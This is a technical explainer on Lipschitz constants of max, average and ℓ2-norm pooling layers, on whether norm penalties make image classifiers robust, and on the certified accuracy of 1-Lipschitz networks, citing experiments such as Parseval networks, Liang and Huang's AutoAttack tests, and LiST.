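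## What does a pooling layer do to a small change, and why does window overlap matter?

A bound on a whole network has to cover its pooling layers as well as its convolutions. The two common kinds of pooling are max pooling, which takes the largest value in each window, and average pooling, which takes the mean. The stride is the number of positions the window moves between outputs. With a 2×2 window and a stride of 2, each value belongs to exactly one window. With a 3×3 window and the same stride, neighbouring windows overlap, and some values belong to four windows.

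### Max pooling

The maximum of one window cannot change by more than the largest change to any single value in it. If the maximum falls, the position that held the old maximum now holds a value no larger than the new maximum, so its value has fallen at least as far. If the maximum rises, the same argument works with the two inputs swapped. The largest single change is no bigger than the Euclidean length of all the changes in the window, so max pooling over one window has an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of 1.

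If the windows don't overlap, the whole layer also has a constant of 1. The squared change in each output is at most the sum of the squared changes in its window, and each input value appears in at most one window. If the windows overlap, some input values are counted more than once when the windows are added up. If no value belongs to more than n windows, the squared output change is at most n times the squared input change, so the constant is at most √n.

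Avant and Morgansen (2021), in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks*, prove that √n is the exact constant. As long as the same positions hold the maxima, max pooling just copies certain inputs to the outputs, which is a linear operation. They illustrate this with the row 1, 1, 4, 2, 3, 2, 1, a window of three and a stride of 2. The outputs are 4, 4 and 3, and the matrix is

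```
0 0 1 0 0 0 0
0 0 1 0 0 0 0
0 0 0 0 1 0 0
```

Each row has a single 1, which marks the input that supplies that output. The columns are therefore perpendicular, and the norm of the matrix is the length of its longest column, here √2. If we raise the 4 to 4.1, the first two outputs both rise by 0.1, and the output vector moves by about 0.141.

Max pooling consists of many linear pieces, one for each arrangement of the maxima. The straight line between two inputs crosses finitely many pieces, and within each piece the output changes by at most the piece's norm times the length of the line inside it. The Lipschitz constant is therefore the largest norm of any piece. For some inputs, one value is the maximum of all n windows that contain it, so that piece's matrix has a column with n ones, which has length √n.

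For a k×k window with stride s, a value can belong to at most ⌈k/s⌉ windows in each direction (⌈ ⌉ means rounding up). It can therefore belong to at most n = ⌈k/s⌉² windows in total, and the constant is ⌈k/s⌉. A 3×3 window has a constant of 2 at stride 2 and 3 at stride 1. Fewer windows fit on a very small map, and *Lipschitz-Margin Training* gives a corrected count for this case. For example, a 3×3 window at stride 1 fits on a 4×4 map in two positions per direction, so its constant is 2 instead of 3.

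These factors multiply like those of any other layer. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, has three max-pooling layers with 3×3 windows and a stride of 2. Together they raise the network's product bound by a factor of 8.

Avant and Morgansen remark that the literature sometimes overlooks the effect of overlap. *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* (2018) gives max pooling a Lipschitz constant of 1 in every ℓp norm, with no condition on the windows. Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues also call it 1-Lipschitz without a caveat in *Achieving Robustness in Classification Using Optimal Transport with Hinge Regularization* (2021). This doesn't cause errors in their own networks, which pool over 2×2 windows that don't overlap. But if a network contained one 3×3 max pool at stride 1 and its constant were taken as 1, every certified radius reported for that network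 could be three times as large as the proof supports.

The overlap factor also depends on the norm. *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, 2017) proves that max pooling has a Lipschitz constant of at most n^(1/p) in the ℓp norm, where n is the number of windows that include each value. With nine windows per value, this bound is 9 in ℓ1 and 3 in ℓ2, and it approaches 1 as p grows. In ℓ∞ the constant is exactly 1 regardless of overlap, because the ℓ∞ norm is the size of the largest single change, and copying that change into nine windows doesn't make it larger. *Parseval Networks* (2017) uses the same fact for convolutions.

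### Average pooling

For a change of a given ℓ2 length, the mean of a k×k window moves most when every value changes by the same amount. If each of the k² values rises by d, the change has length k·d and the mean rises by d, so one window has an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of 1/k. *Lipschitz constant estimation for 1D convolutional neural networks* (2022) gives the equivalent result for a row, where a window of ℓ values has a constant of 1/√ℓ. The windows of a 2×2 average at stride 2 don't overlap, so the whole layer has the same constant as one window, 1/2.

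When windows overlap, multiplying by √n as before gives ⌈k/s⌉/k, the bound Serrurier and colleagues use. For a 3×3 window, it is 1 at stride 1 and 2/3 at stride 2. The stride 1 value is exact, because an even brightening of the whole map passes through unchanged. The stride 2 value is too high, because it assumes one change can be the worst case for every window at once.

To find the exact constant at stride 2, we can start with a single row. Each window of three values shares its first with the previous window and its last with the next. The most effective change is twice as large at the shared positions, giving 2, 1, 2, 1, 2 and so on. Every window then contains 2, 1, 2, whose mean is 5/3. Per output, the squared length of the input change is 2² + 1² = 5 and that of the output change is (5/3)² = 25/9, a ratio of 5/9.

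No other change of the same size changes the output more. In the layer's matrix, each row has a squared length of 1/3 and a dot product of 1/9 with each of its two neighbours. The kind of sum that AOL layers use shows that the matrix's squared norm is at most 1/3 + 1/9 + 1/9 = 5/9. The constant for pooling along one direction is therefore √(5/9), or 0.745. Averaging over a 3×3 window is the same as averaging along one direction and then along the other, so the two constants multiply to 5/9, or 0.556.

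| Window and stride | Most windows per value | Max pooling, ℓ2 | Average pooling, ℓ2 | Either, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2, stride 2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 3×3, stride 2 | 4 | 2 | 5/9 | 1 |
| 3×3, stride 1 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The values for average pooling assume feature maps large enough that the edges don't matter. In ℓ∞, average pooling has a Lipschitz constant of 1 because a mean cannot change by more than the largest change among its inputs.

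### A low constant is not a gain in itself

The apparent advantage of 2×2 average pooling in the table, where it halves ℓ2 distances, comes from its smaller output. If an attacker brightens a whole feature map by 0.1, the pooled map is also brighter by 0.1 everywhere, and the change is half as long in ℓ2 only because the pooled map has a quarter as many values. Useful differences between images shrink in the same way, and a later layer can restore the scale by doubling its weights.

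In a 1-Lipschitz network, a pooling layer with a Lipschitz constant of 1/2 is a disadvantage, because it halves the margins while the certificate is still calculated with a constant of 1. The designer can fix this by dividing the sum of the four values in each window by 2 instead of 4.

Smoothing helps only if it shrinks the attacker's change more than it shrinks the signal, the differences that separate the classes. Suppose images of two classes differ by 0.1 at every position in a row of eight values. An attacker adds the pattern 0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1 and so on, which is the same size as the signal. Averaging neighbouring pairs keeps the signal at 0.1 and removes the attack. Averaging would instead remove the signal and keep the attack if the classes differed by the alternating pattern, say because one has fine stripes, and the attacker brightened the row evenly.

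### Averaging after an edge detector

The effect of averaging also depends on the layers around it. Take the difference kernel [1, −1] again, with its gain of 2|sin(ω/2)| and norm of 2. The averaging kernel [½, ½], at stride 1, has a gain of |cos(ω/2)| and a norm of 1. If the averaging follows the difference, the pair is equivalent to the single kernel [½, 0, −½], and its gain is the product

2|sin(ω/2)| · |cos(ω/2)| = |sin ω|,

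which is never more than 1. The product of the two layer bounds is still 2.

The bound is twice the true value because each layer has its largest gain on a different input. The difference kernel amplifies the alternating wave 1, −1, 1, −1 most, and the average removes that wave. The average passes a constant signal at full strength, but the difference kernel has already removed it. The wave that stays largest through both layers repeats every four values. The difference kernel makes it 1.41 times larger, and the average then multiplies it by 0.71.

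Getting a tighter bound requires treating the two layers together. This is easy when both are linear, because their composition is also linear and has its own spectral norm. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* does this for a convolution and the normalisation layer after it, and the same method would work for average pooling.

This calculation no longer holds if there is a ReLU between the two layers. The difference kernel turns 1, −1, 1, −1 into 2, −2, 2, −2, ReLU turns that into 2, 0, 2, 0, and averaging gives 1, 1, 1, 1. Averaging alone would have removed the wave, but here the wave becomes an even brightening of the same size. Smoothing therefore can't remove a fine pattern that an earlier step has already turned into a broad one.

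Over a whole network, the gap between the bound and the actual sensitivity can be much larger. Zou, Balan and Singh (2018), in *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks*, computed a bound for AlexNet about a thousand times higher than the largest local value they found numerically. Both values are for squared distances, so the factor is about 30 in ordinary distance. The gap comes from all the layers, not just pooling.

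Avant and Morgansen compute a separate bound on the network's sensitivity for the neighbourhood of each image. They identify the ReLU units that cannot become active anywhere in that neighbourhood. If all the inputs to a pooling window stay at zero, its output does too, so they can leave it out of the calculation. Their local bounds are orders of magnitude tighter than the global one.

### Why a blur needs overlap

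Overlap never improves a pooling layer's ℓ2 constant, but it lets the layer smooth before it samples. Average pooling at stride 2 first averages around every position, then samples by keeping every second result. *Discrete Deep Feature Extraction* (2016) gives sampling a constant of 1, so it cannot amplify anything, but it can make one pattern look like another. Keeping every second value of 1, −1, 1, −1 gives 1, 1, which no later layer can distinguish from a uniformly bright region. This is called aliasing, and whether preventing it makes networks harder to attack has to be tested by experiment.

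At stride 2, the output can represent only waves that repeat every four or more input values, and any faster wave appears as a false slower one. A good blur therefore removes the fast waves before sampling and leaves the slow ones unchanged. This table shows the gain of simple averages along one direction. At stride 2, the windows in the first two rows don't overlap, while those in the last two do.

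| Averaging weights | Wave repeats every 8 values | Every 4 | Every 3 | Every 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ½, ½ | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0 |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| ¼, ½, ¼ | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |

A window as wide as the stride removes the fastest wave but only halves the wave that repeats every three values. The weights ¼, ½, ¼ also remove the fastest wave, and they reduce the three-value wave to a quarter. Equal weights over three values remove the three-value wave but let through a third of the fastest one. Both wider windows also weaken the slow wave in the first column, which the output could have represented correctly.

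This extra smoothing raises the worst-case bound little or not at all if the layer takes averages. In two dimensions at stride 2, the weights ¼, ½, ¼ along each direction have an ℓ2 constant of exactly 1/2, the same as 2×2 averaging. Each input value contributes the same total weight to the outputs, so no position is more sensitive than the others. Multiplying the constant for one window by √n gives a looser bound of 0.75.

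Overlapping windows make max pooling more sensitive without adding any blur. If an attacker adds 0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1 to a flat row, every window of two or more values contains a raised one, so every output rises by 0.1, however wide the window. Moving from a 2×2 window at stride 2 to a 3×3 window at the same stride also raises the layer's ℓ2 Lipschitz constant from 1 to 2. A designer who uses max pooling and wants a tight ℓ2 guarantee should therefore avoid overlap, though smoothing by averaging requires it.

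### Every blur discards some signal

Smoothing has a drawback even when the bound stays low, because a blur of any width fails to preserve some distances on a single channel. This follows from the theorem of Hu and colleagues that only shifts, up to sign, preserve all of them.

A blur has several positive weights that add up to 1. Two facts from their proof show that it must weaken some frequencies. The gain at frequency zero is the sum of the weights, so an even brightening passes at full strength. The average of the squared gains over all frequencies is the sum of the squared weights. This sum is less than 1 because several positive weights add up to 1, so the gain must be below 1 at some frequencies.

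The sum of the squared weights also gives the average share of random noise's squared length that remains after smoothing. For a 3×3 average it is 9 × (1/9)² = 1/9, so about a third of the noise's length remains. An even brightening of the same length is not reduced at all, so smoothing can work very well against random noise and still do little against an attacker who chooses the pattern.

*L2-Nonexpansive Neural Networks* (Qian and Wegman, 2018) explains how losing distance between images limits the certified guarantee. For two correctly classified images from different classes, the margins add up to at most √2 times the distance between their score lists, because the order of the two class scores must reverse from one image to the other. In a 1-Lipschitz network the certified radius is the margin divided by √2, so the two radii add up to at most the distance between the score lists. That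 distance is at most the distance between the two images after any earlier layer.

Suppose two such images are 1 apart, with a broad difference of length 0.8 and a fine difference of length 0.6 (the squares add up to 1). Without smoothing, their certified radii could add up to 1. If the first layer removes the fine difference, the radii can add up to at most 0.8. In a 1-Lipschitz network, discarding signal can lower this limit but never raise it.

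An ordinary network has no such limit, and smoothing could help there by removing fine patterns that later layers would otherwise amplify. But later layers can undo a partial blur. If the blur reduces a wave to a quarter of its height, a later filter with a gain of 4 at that frequency restores it. Only patterns that the blur removes completely are certain to stay gone.

A layer with several output channels can shrink the map without losing information. For each 2×2 block, it can output half the sum of the four values in one channel and three suitable differences, also halved, in three others. This transformation is orthogonal, so it preserves all distances. However, it does not smooth, because the three difference channels keep the fine patterns.

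### Pooling in networks with a guarantee

Networks with a guaranteed bound need a pooling layer that has a constant of 1 and preserves as much of the distance between inputs as possible. Qian and Wegman object to max pooling because it loses more distance than necessary. They consider a window that an edge crosses in image A but not in image B, with values of, say, 2, 2, 1, 0 in A and all zero in B. The two windows are a distance of 3 apart, but their maxima are only 2 apart. Half the sum, which is the average rescaled to a constant of 1, gives a distance of 2.5.

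ℓ2-norm pooling replaces the maximum with the Euclidean length of the window, the square root of the sum of the squared values. In this example, it preserves the full distance of 3. Its Lipschitz constant is 1 when windows don't overlap, because the lengths of two vectors cannot differ by more than the distance between them. It also preserves the length of the gradient, since the gradient of a nonzero vector's length has length 1.

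ℓ2-norm pooling does lose other distances. The windows (2, 2, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 0, 0) are 2.45 apart, but both have length 3, so they produce the same output. Reversing the sign of every value in a window doesn't change the output either. Any layer that turns four numbers into one has losses of this kind.

Serrurier and colleagues use ℓ2-norm pooling in their gradient-preserving networks and ordinary max pooling in the networks they compare them with. LipNeXt uses ℓ2-norm pooling once, at the end of the network, where a single window covers the whole map and reduces each channel to one number, so there is no overlap. Mean pooling over an 8×8 map would have a Lipschitz constant of 1/8, which would shrink the margins correspondingly unless the designers rescaled it.

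Like max pooling, ℓ2-norm pooling with overlapping windows can amplify small changes, and it does so more often. With a 3×3 window at stride 1, its output on a flat area is three times the input value, so a uniform change there is also tripled. Max pooling reaches a factor of 3 only where a single value is the maximum of all nine windows that contain it. On flat areas, max pooling passes a uniform change through at its original size.

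Qian and Wegman handle overlap by dividing the input by √n. *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) instead leaves one overlapping layer unchanged. LipSSD is a version of SSD, a network that locates and labels objects in an image, with Lipschitz-limited layers in most of the network. It uses ℓ2-norm pooling wherever the windows don't overlap, but keeps the original SSD's one 3×3 max pool at stride 1. Lébé and colleagues keep this layer partly to stay close to the original design and partly because ℓ2-norm pooling preserves gradients only without overlap. They give its Lipschitz constant as 3 and note that this only rescales the network's overall bound.

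This is a reasonable choice for a detector that is tested with attacks but not certified. In a certified classifier, a factor of 3 in the bound would cut every certified radius to a third for the same margins. Dividing the map by 3 before pooling would reduce the constant to 1, but it would also shrink the margins by the same factor unless later layers compensated.

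## Does shrinking layer norms make a trained network robust?

A Lipschitz bound gives a useful certificate only if every layer, pooling included, has a small known constant. Many researchers have tried a milder approach, keeping an ordinary architecture and adding a penalty or cap to shrink the layer norms. The product of the norms usually stays far too large for a useful certificate, so the only evidence of extra robustness is accuracy under attack.

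*Parseval Networks* gives the theoretical case for shrinking layer norms. If Λ is the network's Lipschitz constant and λ is that of the loss, an attack with budget ε can raise the average loss by at most λ·Λ·ε. For the usual classification loss in ℓ2, λ is at most √2. Reducing Λ lowers this bound, but the bound must be small in absolute terms to rule out a successful attack. With Λ = 1,000 and ε = 36/255, it is about 200, while a network that assigns equal probability to all ten classes has a loss of only 2.3. Halving Λ would still leave the bound far too large.

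### Parseval networks and a one-step attack

Cisse and colleagues tested Parseval networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They started from wide ResNets, which have more channels per layer than usual, and added the penalty that pulls weight matrices towards orthogonality. They also replaced the sum at each shortcut with a weighted average, so that the constants of the two branches no longer add.

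They attacked with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes the gradient once and moves every pixel value by the full ℓ∞ limit in the direction that raises the loss. They reported attack strength as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, 20·log₁₀(‖x‖/‖δ‖), so a higher number means a weaker attack. At 33 decibels, the strongest attack in their main results, the norm of the image is about 45 times the norm of the change. A pixel value of 0.5 would change by about 3/255 at that strength and by a little over 1/255 at 40 decibels. The changes were even smaller if they computed the ratio after standardising the pixel values.

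| Dataset and training | Network | Unaltered images | 40 dB | 33 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | ordinary | 95.63% | 76.62% | 67.21% |
| | Parseval | 96.28% | 81.76% | 69.10% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | ordinary | 95.49% | 86.75% | 84.87% |
| | Parseval | 96.08% | 86.89% | 84.53% |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | ordinary | 79.70% | 44.62% | 34.49% |
| | Parseval | 80.72% | 55.41% | 41.19% |
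| CIFAR-100, adversarial | ordinary | 79.23% | 56.71% | 51.78% |
| | Parseval | 80.19% | 58.86% | 39.56% |

Cisse and colleagues concluded that their method significantly improves robustness. Clean accuracy rose slightly, and accuracy under attack rose by up to almost 11 points on CIFAR-100. But at 33 decibels on CIFAR-10, the Parseval changes added 2 points to the ordinary network's accuracy, while adversarial training, here also with a one-step attack, added nearly 18. Combining the two methods on CIFAR-100 gave accuracy 12 points lower at 33 decibels than adversarial training alone. With the orthogonality penalty but without the weighted averages, the CIFAR-10 network reached 61.38%, below the ordinary network.

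Qian and Wegman later wrote that earlier work of this kind, such as Parseval networks, often reported robustness under weak attacks or small budgets, and that none of these methods matched adversarial training. In their view, a small Lipschitz constant is not enough without large margins and distance-preserving layers. Liang and Huang (2020), in *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness*, described the same results as a slight improvement in most cases and a loss in some.

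The main weakness is the attack, FGSM. It follows the gradient at the original image in a straight line, so it is more likely than PGD to miss adversarial examples where the loss surface is curved.

### Norm penalties under AutoAttack

Liang and Huang ran a much harder test, training four convolutional networks on CIFAR-10: VGG-11, a plain stack of layers, and three designs with shortcuts (ResNet-18, SENet-18 and RegNetX). They shrank the layer norms in three ways. Weight decay reduces every weight by a small proportion at each training step. Singular value clipping lowers any singular value of a convolution that exceeds a threshold. Norm decay, their own method, penalises each layer's ℓ1 or ℓ∞ norm. These norms are computed from sums of absolute weights, which was up to 14,000 times faster than computing the spectral norm.

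Liang and Huang then attacked the networks with AutoAttack. At ℓ∞ budgets of 8/255 and 4/255, every network had essentially zero robust accuracy, with or without a penalty, so they reduced the budget to 1/255 to see any effect. The table shows robust accuracy at that budget for the strongest version of each penalty in their main comparison.

| Network | No penalty | Weight decay | Clipping | ℓ1 norm decay | ℓ∞ norm decay |
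|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 60.2% | 56.3% | 48.8% | 56.5% | 56.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 37.0% | 28.2% | 35.2% | 24.5% | 20.0% |
| SENet-18 | 35.7% | 23.5% | 30.5% | 33.6% | 28.6% |
| RegNetX | 34.8% | 23.7% | 27.7% | 29.2% | 23.2% |

Robust accuracy fell in all 16 cases, but the strong weight decay raised clean accuracy by 1.1 to 1.8 points on every network. The penalties therefore had their usual effect on ordinary generalisation.

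Milder penalties had no consistent effect. On ResNet-18, a weight decay of 0.0001 lowered robust accuracy from 37.0% to 33.9%, while 0.00001 raised it to 40.9%, so differences of a few points look like noise. Clipping the singular values at 1.5 raised the same network's robust accuracy to 43.2%, so the results don't show that every norm limit does harm. But none of these limits produced any robustness at the usual budget, and strong ones reduced the little there was.

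An ordinary ResNet-18 kept 37% accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255 and almost none at 4/255, whereas the ordinary network in the Parseval experiments kept 67% under FGSM at roughly 3/255. The networks and training differ, but such a large gap suggests that FGSM missed many adversarial examples.

The penalties may have failed because they missed some of the layers. The networks also contained batch normalisation, which divides each channel by its standard deviation and multiplies it by a learned factor. Both numbers are fixed after training, so the layer only rescales the channels, and its norm is the largest ratio of learned factor to standard deviation in any channel. Liang and Huang found that in some runs these norms grew very large while the convolutions' norms shrank, seemingly offsetting the reduction. However, when they also capped the batch-normalisation norms at 5, robust accuracy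 was about the same as without any penalty.

Batch normalisation is a problem for norm limits in general. *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (2026) shows that the sensitivity of a network with batch normalisation can explode even if every weight matrix is orthogonal and the network has no nonlinear functions.

Liang and Huang also measured the layers of networks known to be robust. They trained the same four architectures with three versions of adversarial training and compared the ℓ∞ norms of the layers with those of the ordinary networks. The robust networks' norms were about as large or larger. *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports the same for weight norms, even under a weight decay so strong that training failed. It conjectures that a network with small weights cannot fit the adversarial examples in its training set,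 but notes that this needs larger experiments.

### Large layer norms, small slopes

The argument for norm penalties is that large layer norms give the network a large Lipschitz constant, which makes its scores change sharply near real images, which lets small changes to an image flip its label. Liang and Huang dispute the first two steps.

Their counterexample to the first step uses two layers. One multiplies its first input by 100 and its second by 0, and the next does the reverse. Each layer has a norm of 100, so the product of the norms is 10,000. But the second layer zeroes the only input the first one keeps, so the output is always zero and the true Lipschitz constant is 0.

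Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, found that the same looseness restricts what a network can learn when training penalises the product of the layer norms. For example, the absolute value |x| has a slope no steeper than 1, and a ReLU network can compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The first layer produces x and −x, and the last layer adds the two results after the ReLU. In ℓ∞ the first layer has a norm of 1 and the last has a norm of 2, because it adds two numbers that could both rise by the full amount, so the bound is 2. The two numbers never rise together, since one of them is always zero, but the product of the norms does not reflect this.

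In ℓ∞, any ReLU network that computes |x| must have a bound of at least 2. Huster and colleagues prove this using a quantity they call intrinsic variability. For a function of one variable, it is the sum of the sizes of all the changes in slope, plus the steepness at the far left and the far right. For |x|, the slope changes by 2 and the steepness at each end is 1, which gives 4. A ReLU network whose layer norms multiply to k has an intrinsic variability of at most 2k along any line through its input space, so k must be at least 2 for the network to compute |x|.

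The bound is looser for functions with more bends. A zigzag with slopes of 1 and −1 and nine corners has an intrinsic variability of 20, so its bound is at least 10 and any certificate based on that bound is at least ten times too small. The sine function's slope never exceeds 1, but it bends forever, so no finite bound is enough to approximate it everywhere to any desired accuracy. The proof covers only ℓ∞, and the inequality used to extend it to ℓ2 does not hold for every matrix. But the small network for |x| also has a bound of 2 in ℓ2, where both layers have a norm of 1.41.

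Their experiments fit this account. They trained a network with one hidden layer on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and penalised the product of its layer norms. Strengthening the penalty at first increased the number of certified images, but later only reduced clean accuracy. Adding layers helped little. The certificates were as weak on the training images as on new ones, which suggests that the networks were too restricted to fit the data.

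Huster and colleagues blame the method of bounding for this and defend the Lipschitz idea itself. For a set of images in which any two from different classes are more than c apart, they construct a function with a Lipschitz constant of 2/c that classifies every image correctly, even after any change smaller than c/2. Its score is 1 at each image of one class and −1 at each image of the other, and it falls steadily to 0 at a distance of c/2. On CIFAR-10, 95% of the images are at least 0.392 in ℓ∞ from the nearest image of another class. Half of that is about 50/255, several times the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. They admit that this function would probably do badly on new images, because it amounts to memorising the old ones, but it shows that a function with a small Lipschitz constant can classify a given set of images accurately.

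One of two ways to act on this diagnosis is to change the network. If we replace ReLU with the sorting activation described earlier, the bound for |x| is no longer loose. The first layer computes x/√2 and −x/√2, sorting puts the larger one first, and the last layer subtracts the second from the first and divides by √2 to give |x|. Every layer has an ℓ2 norm of exactly 1.

The other is to compute a better bound. Huster and colleagues discuss a method that treats two layers together and takes the largest norm over every combination of active and inactive ReLU units. This gives the correct value of 1 for |x| and produced better certificates on MNIST. It still overestimates when it counts combinations that no input can cause. Luo and colleagues list methods for deeper networks. SeqLip accounts for how well the directions stretched by one layer match those stretched by the next. LipSDP describes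 the activation functions with quadratic constraints and solves an optimisation problem.

In deep networks, the product of the layer norms can bear no relation to how the network behaves. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, trained a language model with 145 million parameters and a cap on the norm of every weight matrix. To match the accuracy of an uncapped model, they had to loosen the cap until the network's Lipschitz bound reached 10²⁶⁴. Yet on a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation in the capped model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the uncapped one.

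### Sensitivity near the data

Even an exact Lipschitz constant can be misleading, because it is a worst case over all inputs, including inputs that are not images. The local Lipschitz constant is the same quantity restricted to a region, such as the points within ε of a given image.

Attacks such as PGD and AutoAttack exploit local sensitivity. They search only within the perturbation budget around an input, so a steep slope elsewhere does not affect whether they succeed. They can succeed only if the margin can fall to zero within that region. Limiting the network's global Lipschitz constant limits every local constant at once, but this is a much stronger condition than robustness requires.

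Liang and Huang turned this into a proof that a perfectly robust network can have an arbitrarily large Lipschitz constant. They assume that images of different classes are more than 2ε apart, so the regions of radius ε around them never overlap. To simplify the argument, they number the classes and let the network output a single number, which they round to the nearest class number.

1. Define a function that equals the class number everywhere within ε of that class's images. The regions are separate, so the function has no jumps inside them.
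2. By a standard theorem, some neural network matches this function to within 0.1 on all the regions. Since 0.1 is less than 0.5, the rounding always gives the right class, and no attack within ε succeeds.
3. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Add two more regions where no image can be, one with all values between 2 and 3 and the other with all values between u and 4, where u is slightly more than 3. Ask for an output of −1.1 in one and 0.1 in the other.
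4. The network matches these too, to within 0.1, so its output must rise by at least 1 between the two regions. If u = 3.001, the regions are 0.001 apart in ℓ∞ and the Lipschitz constant is at least 1,000. Moving u closer to 3 makes it as large as we like.

The steep part doesn't have to lie outside the range of real pixel values. The same construction works between the classes, where a robust classifier has to change its answer somewhere, however abruptly. The proof is limited, though, because it shows only that such networks exist, not that training finds them or that a steep network is likely to be robust. The measurements of adversarially trained networks are better evidence on that point, although they concern layer norms and not the Lipschitz constant itself.

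Local sensitivity is hard to measure. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) notes that computing the local Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-complete. According to Luo and colleagues, exact methods therefore work only for small networks. Fast-Lip computes an upper bound from the ReLU units that can switch on or off near the image, much as Avant and Morgansen do. CLEVER estimates the constant from sampled gradients, which often gives a value closer to the true constant but not a guaranteed bound.

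### Penalising local sensitivity

If attacks exploit local sensitivity, we could penalise that instead of the layer norms. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) tried a simple version of this in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*. They add random noise to each training image and compare the network's representations of the original and noisy images just before the final layer. They penalise the network if the two representations are further apart than L times the size of the noise, with L set to 0.032.

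Penalising layer norms helped on MNIST. For a network with an ordinary final layer, the average change needed by the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest ℓ2 change that flips the label, rose from 0.91 to 1.79. On CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the researchers concluded that the penalty gave almost no benefit with an ordinary final layer. It lowered clean accuracy by 2.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 8 on Imagenette. The best results on MNIST and CIFAR-10 came from combining the penalty with a different final layer, which assigns an image to the class of the nearest stored example.

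The network also failed to meet the target. On CIFAR-10, 95% of the noisy pairs broke the limit. Making the penalty ten times stronger reduced this to 40%, but clean accuracy fell from 75.5% to 67.0%.

Random noise is also a poor test of worst-case sensitivity. Suppose a score near some image changes by g per unit of distance in its steepest direction. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions, so a random change of unit length typically moves the score by only g/√3072, or about g/55. A network can therefore have a small penalty while remaining steep in the direction an attacker would choose.

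Khan and colleagues used FGSM, PGD and Carlini–Wagner, and left AutoAttack to future work. They report that in early experiments they made the easy mistake of letting the attack maximise the whole training loss, including the Lipschitz penalty. The penalty works against the attack, so the networks seemed far more robust than they were.

### A cap that did help

Newhouse and colleagues, by contrast, provide evidence that a lower Lipschitz bound can make a network more robust. They trained two fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, one with a Lipschitz bound of 15.2 and the other with a bound of 7,618.8. Both reached about 45% clean accuracy, which is low because networks without convolutions do poorly on photographs. They then attacked both with increasing ℓ2 budgets on 2,000 test images. The network with the lower bound kept more of its accuracy at larger budgets. The probability it gave to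 the correct class started lower than the other network's but declined slowly, while the other's dropped sharply.

The comparison is confounded because the two networks used different optimisers. The low-bound network used Muon, whose updates have a known spectral norm, together with a cap that shrinks mainly the largest singular values after each update. The other used AdamW, a more common optimiser, with weight decay. The comparison also covers only one pair of small networks. Rescaling the scores could produce the 500-fold ratio between the bounds, so the main evidence of robustness is the accuracy under attack.

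Still, this cap plausibly worked where the penalties of Liang and Huang did not because it made the network 1-Lipschitz in the sense defined earlier, provided the inputs are pixel values between 0 and 1. Newhouse and colleagues measure distances as root-mean-square values, which divide the Euclidean length by the square root of the number of entries. With 3,072 inputs and ten scores, we convert their bounds to ordinary ℓ2 by multiplying by √(10/3072), or 0.057. The capped network's bound of 15.2 becomes 0.87, and the other network's bound of 7,618.8 becomes 435. To certify an image at 36/255, the capped network needs a margin of only about 0.17, while the other would need a margin of 87.

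## How accurate are networks with a guaranteed sensitivity bound?

A small Lipschitz bound makes a certificate possible, but the certified radius also depends on the margin, and ordinary training does not reliably produce large margins. In *LiST*, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 several times, each time with the network's Lipschitz bound fixed at a different value, and measured certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255.

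| Lipschitz bound | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.14% | 55.89% |
| 4 | 78.17% | 62.12% |
| 16 | 85.49% | 47.20% |
| 32 | 86.73% | 30.83% |
| 128 | 88.55% | 0.77% |
| none | 92.95% | no certificate |

The guarantee for the network with a bound of 128 is valid but covers less than 1% of the test images. Dividing the network's scores by 128 would make it 1-Lipschitz without changing any prediction or certified radius, so a network can be 1-Lipschitz and still have almost no useful certificates.

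The cause is the usual classification loss, cross-entropy, which turns the scores into probabilities and takes the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability. If the correct class leads all nine rivals by a margin M, the loss is log(1 + 9e^(−M)). With a bound of 128, an image with a certified radius of only 0.035, a quarter of the test radius, already has M = 6.3 and a loss of 0.016, so enlarging its margin further reduces the loss by almost nothing. With a bound of 1, an image at the full test radius of 0.141 has M = 0.2 and a loss of 2.12, hardly below the 2.30 of an image with no margin. Training therefore keeps increasing the margins of easy images, seemingly at the expense of classifying difficult ones correctly. The best certified accuracy comes from a bound between these two.

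### Losses that reward margin

A better loss has a target margin. Brau and colleagues give a general form that Prach and Lampert introduced with their AOL layers. It subtracts an offset m from the correct class's score, divides all scores by a temperature t, applies cross-entropy and multiplies the result by t. With two classes, this is

t · log(1 + e^((m − M)/t)).

The offset is the margin that training aims for, usually √2·L·ε, or 0.2 for a 1-Lipschitz network at 36/255. As the temperature t approaches zero, the formula becomes max(0, m − M), which is zero for every image with a margin of at least m. A higher temperature still rewards larger margins, which improves certified accuracy at large radii but lowers clean accuracy. Changing the Lipschitz bound, as Chiron and colleagues did, has the same effect as changing the temperature, because dividing the scores by t multiplies the bound by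 1/t.

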